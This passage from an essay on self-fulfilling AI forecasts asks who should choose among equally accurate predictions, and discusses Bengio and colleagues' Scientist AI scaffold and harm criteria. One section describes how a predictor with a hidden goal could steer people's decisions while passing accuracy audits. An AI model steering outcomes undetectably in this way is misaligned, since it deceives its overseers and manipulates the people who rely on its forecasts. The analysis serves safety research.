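A predictor pursues these gains only if its training rewards them. In the simplest kind of training, developers record a forecast, wait for the outcome and adjust the forecast toward it, as if the forecast had not affected the outcome. Machine learning researchers call this a stop-gradient because the calculation that improves the forecast stops before it reaches the forecast's effect on the world. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this kind of training can settle only at fixed points, and that it does settle at one if it starts close enough and people's reactions there are not too strong.

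For Maya, gradual training does what the repeated corrections did, but in smaller steps and with real people, so it ends at the same stable points. If the forecast starts at exactly 0.5, the first few people's decisions can push it in either direction. For the contrarian Maya, full corrections never settle, but gradual training brings the forecast to 0.5 because its steps are small.

Oesterheld and colleagues think such predictors would probably be safer, because their forecasts are honest and their training doesn't search for the fixed point that best serves some goal. That seems right, but the starting point still determines what Maya concludes. If the developers first train the system on records of people who heard no forecast, it starts at 0.4 and moves to 0.146. If they start it from a model of enthusiastic donors, it may end at 0.854. Either way, the developers might never learn that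 the other result was possible.

The influence can also return when a company selects among predictors. Suppose it trains twenty versions in this way and keeps the one with the best average score. None of the versions took account of its own effect on people, but the scores the company compares depend on that effect. With the Maya who gives 95% credence, the company would tend to keep a version that ended at the lower fixed point. Reinforcement learning, which makes forecasts more likely when high scores follow them, also leads back to reports like 0.032. Hudson lists other ways the influence can return, including when a model learns to search for high-scoring forecasts and when a model trained only on historical data is then used in a world it can influence.

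### Accurate forecasts on demand

Perdomo gives an efficient way for a predictor to learn a correct public prediction from experience, which the 1954 proofs lacked. The method adjusts each forecast to cancel the errors accumulated so far, and the finished predictor picks at random from the forecasting rules it used along the way. Its average error shrinks with the square root of the number of people. The guarantee has limited practical use for Maya, because the bound requires about 25,000 people to be 95% sure that the average forecast is within 5 percentage points of the share who endorse the plan, and the method has to learn from each person's conclusion before it makes the next forecast.

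The guarantee also does not determine which fixed point the predictor will find. A predictor that gave half of the people a forecast of 0.146 and the other half 0.854 would pass every test of this kind. If the only test is that forecasts match outcomes on average, the method can pass by giving each person a forecast of either 0 or 1.

Perdomo also gives an example of a forecast that passes such tests but explains nothing. The event's true probability is always 0.01 closer to one half than the forecast, except that a forecast of exactly one half makes it 0.51. A predictor that mixes forecasts of one half and slightly more than one half is right on average, but its squared error is about 0.25, as large as any forecast could produce here. Forecasting 0 or 1 would reduce the error to 0.01. Perdomo concludes that a good predictor should steer outcomes as well as match them. This makes sense for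 a school that forecasts which pupils will drop out and wants fewer of them to. In Maya's case, the remedies above were meant to prevent steering toward whatever is easiest to predict, and a smaller squared error is no reason to think that she has reached the conclusion she would endorse. These methods also can't learn from reflection that never takes place, because it produces no outcome to score.

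## Who should choose: the predictor, its builders, a fixed rule or the person

A predictor rewarded only for honesty could give Maya any of three forecasts, and its reward doesn't favor any of them. If nobody chooses among them, something incidental, such as where its training started, will determine whether she is likely to give away half her income. The predictor, its builders or Maya could choose, or a fixed rule could determine the forecast.

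### Leaving it to the predictor

The case for letting the predictor choose is that it may have the most information. It might predict that Maya would visit the charities and become a good judge of them if she heard 0.854, but would avoid the subject and feel vaguely guilty for years if she heard 0.146. A friend who knew this would tell her 0.854, and she would probably be grateful.

An auditor can't tell from a predictor's forecasts why it chose them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues give a simple example in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. A number moves up or down by one at each step. The predictor forecasts the probability of an upward move, and any forecast between 1/4 and 3/4 becomes the true probability. A predictor that had somehow acquired the goal of getting the number to 10 could forecast 3/4 every time. Starting from zero, the number would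 reach 10 after 20 steps on average, and an auditor would find that about three quarters of the moves went up, as forecast. A predictor that aimed for −10 could forecast 1/4 every time and have an equally good record.

Among people like Maya, the same freedom would let a predictor change about seven decisions in ten. Training it for accuracy alone doesn't protect against this, because the conclusion that is easiest to predict can score best. If the predictor has information that favors one outcome, it can report this to whoever is choosing without having the power to choose.

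### Criteria that the builders write in advance

Bengio and colleagues want to take the choice away from the predictor. In their proposed system, Scientist AI, the predictor is a neural network that estimates how likely statements are, given a fixed body of data. A separate layer of code, the scaffold, decides which of the predictor's answers to release, if any.

The predictor doesn't have to choose among self-consistent answers, because it treats a released forecast as an intervention, a value the scaffold sets from outside. If the scaffold sets the announcement to 0.3, there is one correct probability that Maya will endorse the plan, 0.273. If the predictor instead treated the announcement as ordinary evidence, it might infer from an announcement of 0.854 that Maya had been generous all along. An intervention can change the predictor's expectations about what happens afterwards, but not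 its beliefs about her past. Training also applies a stop-gradient to the released forecast, so the predictor isn't rewarded for making her easier to predict.

The scaffold then looks for an announcement q that satisfies

q = Q(Maya endorses | do(announcement = q)),

where Q is the predictor's estimate and "do" marks the intervention. This is the condition g(p) = p again, with the predictor's estimate of Maya's reactions in place of her real ones. If the estimate is right, the scaffold finds 0.146, 0.5 and 0.854. Bengio and colleagues require it to choose among them by explicit criteria that people can audit. The criteria they accept include how well the predictor fits its training data, its calibration on that data, its results on fixed tests, how closely a candidate satisfies the equation, and which candidate has the lowest predicted probability of harm.

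Of these criteria, only predicted harm can separate Maya's three outcomes. The same predictor produces all three, so its fit, calibration and test results are the same whichever one the scaffold announces, and all three satisfy the equation exactly.

When no announcement satisfies the equation, the scaffold can release the one that comes closest, but a tiny difference in error can then decide a person's verdict. The person in the earlier example rejects the plan when told 0.5 or more and endorses it when told less. Announcing 0.5 makes the true probability of endorsement 0, an error of 0.5, while announcing 0.49 makes it 1, an error of 0.51. Both forecasts are badly wrong, but the scaffold would announce 0.5 because its error is 0.01 smaller, and the person would then reject the plan.

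Writing the criteria down is still a large improvement on leaving the choice to the predictor, because outsiders can read them and object. But an audit can check only whether the scaffold followed its criteria, not whether they were the right ones for Maya.

### Whose idea of harm?

To use the harm criterion, the designers describe a harmful event in ordinary language, and the predictor estimates how likely the event would be after each candidate announcement. This works well when nearly everyone agrees that the event is harmful. In the newspaper example, where forecasts of a 10% and a 90% chance of a bank run scored equally well, a scaffold built to pick the less harmful forecast would announce 10%.

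Bengio and colleagues' examples are also uncontroversial, and include an AI system escaping human oversight and severe mental harm to many users of a chatbot. But Maya giving her money away wouldn't noticeably change the chance of any of these, so her case stays tied unless the designers name a harm closer to her life. Suppose giving would raise her chance of falling into serious debt from 2% to 10%, but lower the chance that a clinic she would support closes from 60% to 20%.

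| Harm the designers name | No announcement | 0.146 | 0.5 | 0.854 | Least harmful forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya falls into serious debt | 5.2% | 3.2% | 6.0% | 8.8% | 0.146 |
| The clinic closes | 44.0% | 54.1% | 40.0% | 25.9% | 0.854 |

Designers who name the debt as the harmful event have in effect decided that Maya will probably keep her money, and those who name the clinic's closing have decided that she probably won't. Naming both doesn't help much. The harmful event either happens or doesn't, so defining it as "either of these happens" counts a debt and a closed clinic as equally bad. Here that definition would favor 0.854, because the clinic's closing is the likelier of the two.

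Bengio and colleagues say that identifying the right harm is a very difficult normative question, and they leave it unresolved. They add that their description of harm needn't be perfect for their purposes, because it affects only the safety check and their analysis of the system. That seems fair for a check that blocks rare disasters, where a rough description will catch most of what matters. The argument is much less convincing when the same description also decides every tie between conclusions that a reasonable person could reach.

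Another problem is that the safety check counts only the harm that releasing a forecast adds compared with saying nothing. It withholds the forecast if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm (the logarithm of the odds) by a set amount. If another criterion had picked 0.854 for Maya, announcing it would raise the log-odds of debt by about 0.57, so with a limit of 0.5 she would hear nothing. But if the harm is the clinic's closing, the check misses that the clinic is more likely to close after silence than after an announcement of either 0.5 or 0.854. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they assume silence is the cautious option, and that cases where it carries its own risks need separate analysis.

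### A rule that ignores what the outcomes are

Builders can avoid naming harms by adopting a rule that doesn't depend on what the outcomes mean. For example, they could follow the corrections from the unannounced outcome or report Heitzig's least self-consistent set. Nobody can adjust such a rule to suit a particular case, and the person who writes it doesn't need to know about Maya.

Whoever writes the rule may still know how it will work out on average. Suppose a million people react as Maya does, and their chances of endorsing the plan if left alone are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.6. About 400,000 would give if no prediction were announced. If the predictor follows the corrections for each person, about 323,000 will give. If it announces the fixed point nearest to each person's unannounced outcome, about 391,000 will. Neither rule mentions giving, but a rule-writer with good survey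 data could change the number of people who give by about 68,000 by choosing between them.

One safeguard is to adopt a single rule for many questions before anyone has data on how people lean. A rule that helps its author's cause on one question may then hurt it on another. This makes abuse harder, but it is no reason to think the rule gives the answer Maya would endorse.

Heitzig's rule is also incomplete, as Heitzig points out, because it produces a set while the scaffold releases one output. If the system must give Maya one number, or must act, someone has to decide how to get from the set to that number or action.

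### Maya chooses a rule before she hears anything

Maya has an obvious claim to choose, since it is her income and she will have to live with the conclusion. At the start of the year, the builders could explain the possible rules and let her pick one, including a rule that she be told nothing. She would choose before any prediction could influence her, and would then hear only predictions she had asked for.

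But her choice of procedure may not be neutral if she knows herself well. If she suspects that she leans slightly against giving, choosing to follow the corrections amounts to choosing "reject", and asking for the highest self-consistent forecast amounts to choosing "endorse". If she asks for the highest forecast out of an unexamined wish to be generous, she hears 0.854 and probably ends the year in favor of the plan, and her wish then looks like a considered judgment.

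She could spend six months thinking without a forecast before choosing. By then she would have done some of the reflection that her choice ought to rest on, and she might no longer have a choice to make. If she then gave forecasts half the weight she would have given them in January, only one outcome would be self-consistent, whatever she would conclude on her own. The kidney experiments couldn't settle whether people react less to forecasts after they have thought for a while.

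Waiting has a price too. If a forecast would have sent Maya to the charities' records, she gets that push six months late.

### Maya chooses from a list

The predictor could instead list the conclusions she might reach, explain that she would reach any one of them if it alone were announced, and ask which she wanted. This seems to respect her more than any rule does. But a list, like a range, is also an announcement, and after reading it she may no longer be able to reach some of the conclusions on it.

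Yes-or-no verdicts show the difficulty most clearly. Suppose Maya and her colleague Ines would each endorse the plan if told only "you will endorse it", and reject it if told only "you will reject it". They differ in how they react to seeing both predictions.

| What she hears | Maya | Ines |
|---|---|---|
| Only "you will endorse it" | endorses | endorses |
| Only "you will reject it" | rejects | rejects |
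| Both, and she picks "endorse" | rejects | endorses |
| Both, and she picks "reject" | rejects | rejects |

Maya learns from the list that a year of thought could take her either way. She infers that the arguments for giving can't be very strong, and that nobody could blame her for keeping the money. Even if she picks "endorse" on the first day, this thought wears away at her, and by December she rejects the plan. Showing her the list therefore has the same result as announcing "you will reject it". Both conclusions were open to her when the predictor drew up the list, and reading it closed one of them. (Someone else might go the other way, reasoning that if she could live happily with giving, and others need the money more, she ought to give.)

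Ines takes the list as permission to make up her own mind. She spends the year getting to know the charities if she picks "endorse", or planning for her family if she picks "reject", and either way she stands by her choice. The choice is real, but she makes it on the first day, before she has done any of the reflecting. She might simply take whichever verdict is printed first, which would let the person who laid out the page choose for her. The builders could print the verdicts in random order to stop anyone from exploiting this, but the order would still determine her choice.

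They could also show Ines the reasons each of her later selves would give. But if she would stand by either conclusion after reading them all, she still has to choose without their help.

Heitzig's test for sets doesn't distinguish Ines from Maya. Heitzig assumes that someone who hears a set may narrow it and then act as though the narrower set had been the whole answer. Ines does this when she picks "endorse" and carries on as if she had heard nothing else. Maya can't, because she remembers that the other verdict was on the list.

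A predictor that models announcements as interventions could predict how each woman would react to the list. But if the builders know that the list will lead Maya to reject the plan, they choose "reject" on her behalf by showing it to her. They could warn her about this first, but the warning is another prediction, and she may react to that too.

### Who chooses the chooser?

Even if Maya chooses, someone has already decided that she should choose, whether she does so in January or June, and whether she has a list to choose from. We can ask who should make those decisions and by what rule, and then ask the same question about whatever answer we give.

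Maya's own reflection could settle the procedure if her preference about procedures didn't depend on what anyone predicted about it. For example, if she would come to prefer hearing no forecasts about giving, whatever she was told about that preference, that would settle both the procedure and the question about giving. But her views about procedures may be as easy to influence as her views about charity. If she would come to trust the corrections after hearing that she would, and to prefer the list after hearing that instead, moving the question up a level repeats the problem. There may be no higher level that avoids it, and each level could take her another year of thought.

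If the tie persists, someone has to end the regress by making a decision. People already do this when they choose between careers that their values don't rank, and they don't usually feel afterwards that the choice was a sham. But the tie does change what qualifies someone to choose. As long as there is a fact about which conclusion Maya would endorse, the best-informed chooser has an advantage, and that may well be the predictor. If all the relevant facts are in and she would still stand by either conclusion, the predictor has no more information about her values to add, so the main argument for letting it choose no longer applies. It then makes more sense to base the decision about who chooses on who has to live with the result.

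That favors Maya. Leaving the final choice to her is also safer than leaving it to the others, because her mistakes mainly affect her own life and she can often reconsider. Accurate forecasts hide a predictor's choices. People can criticize the builders' criteria or a fixed rule, but a single bad criterion could tilt the decisions of millions of people in the same direction. The main objection to Maya is that she chooses before she has finished reflecting. This seems to me a reason to let her choose late and revise her choice, not to give the choice to someone who knows less about her and has less at stake.

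Many people won't want to choose a procedure, so the builders must set a default. For a system that only answers questions, the best default is probably silence, since it leaves people roughly where they would have been anyway. A system that manages Maya's money has no equally neutral option, because leaving the money where it is amounts to acting on "reject".

### One announcement to many people

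Letting each person choose works only if each can have a separate forecast. Suppose a town of 1,000 people is raising money for a clinic, which will open if at least half of them contribute. Most residents will contribute only if the announced share of contributors is high enough for them, and the town as a whole has the same reaction function as Maya. If the predictor announces 14.6%, about 146 people contribute and the clinic doesn't open. If it announces 85.4%, about 854 do and it opens. One resident can't choose the high forecast while her neighbor chooses the low one, because each responds to what the others seem likely to do. Whoever chooses the announcement therefore decides whether the clinic opens for everyone, including people who never wanted one.

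Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, argues that prediction markets can already coordinate people in this way. Traders in these markets bet on events such as elections, and the public reads the price as a probability. A visible price makes private guesses common knowledge, meaning that people know the number and know that others know it too. After the presidential debate in June 2024, for example, the odds on the platform Polymarket that Joe Biden would withdraw rose from about 19% to roughly 50% by the next day. Nechepurenko thinks that donors, party officials and journalists were then reacting to the odds as well as to the debate. Ordinary voters seem to respond much less, but they can only choose among the candidates whom donors and officials keep in the race.

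According to Nechepurenko, a price has most influence when a change in it lasts, many traders are behind it and prices on other platforms match. Donald Trump's price rose by about 11 points after the debate, but only 2 points of that rise were left four hours later. It rose by about the same amount after the attempt to assassinate him in July, and that rise lasted in full. Nechepurenko therefore expects the July change to have had much more influence. This inference is based on trading patterns and some rough estimates, not on measurements of what anyone did in response.

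Nechepurenko cites a more worrying comparison of platforms, in which the most visible market in the 2024 election cycle was also the least accurate. If influence depends more on visibility than on accuracy, the forecast that binds everyone may come from whichever forecaster is best known. In a market with few traders, it may come from a handful of people placing large bets.

For a public forecast, the counterpart to letting Maya choose is letting the public vote. Some evidence suggests that people would accept the result of a collective procedure. *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target*, a 2022 survey, asked roughly 1,000 US-based workers how society should settle moral disagreements. Respondents generally favored procedures such as democracy, debate between well-intentioned experts or thinking for a long time. They still favored these procedures when asked to suppose that the result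 was the opposite of their own view on subjects like abortion.

That suggests people can agree on where to stop the regress without knowing which conclusion it will produce. But in a second survey, which the researchers designed to challenge the first, support weakened when the decision-makers held moral or political beliefs opposite to the respondent's. A selection rule written by a company or charity with known sympathies could meet the same resistance. Respondents also tended to expect the procedures to lead toward their own views, so they may have been approving partly of the result they expected. And a general liking for democracy doesn't show that people would accept a vote on which prediction to announce.

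Such a vote would also influence the outcome before the predictor announced anything. If 60% of the town voted for the high forecast, and people took this as a sign that 60% would contribute, about 62% would contribute. If people then kept adjusting to one another's intentions, the share would climb toward 85%. Keeping the tally secret would help only a little, because announcing the forecast would still reveal which side won.
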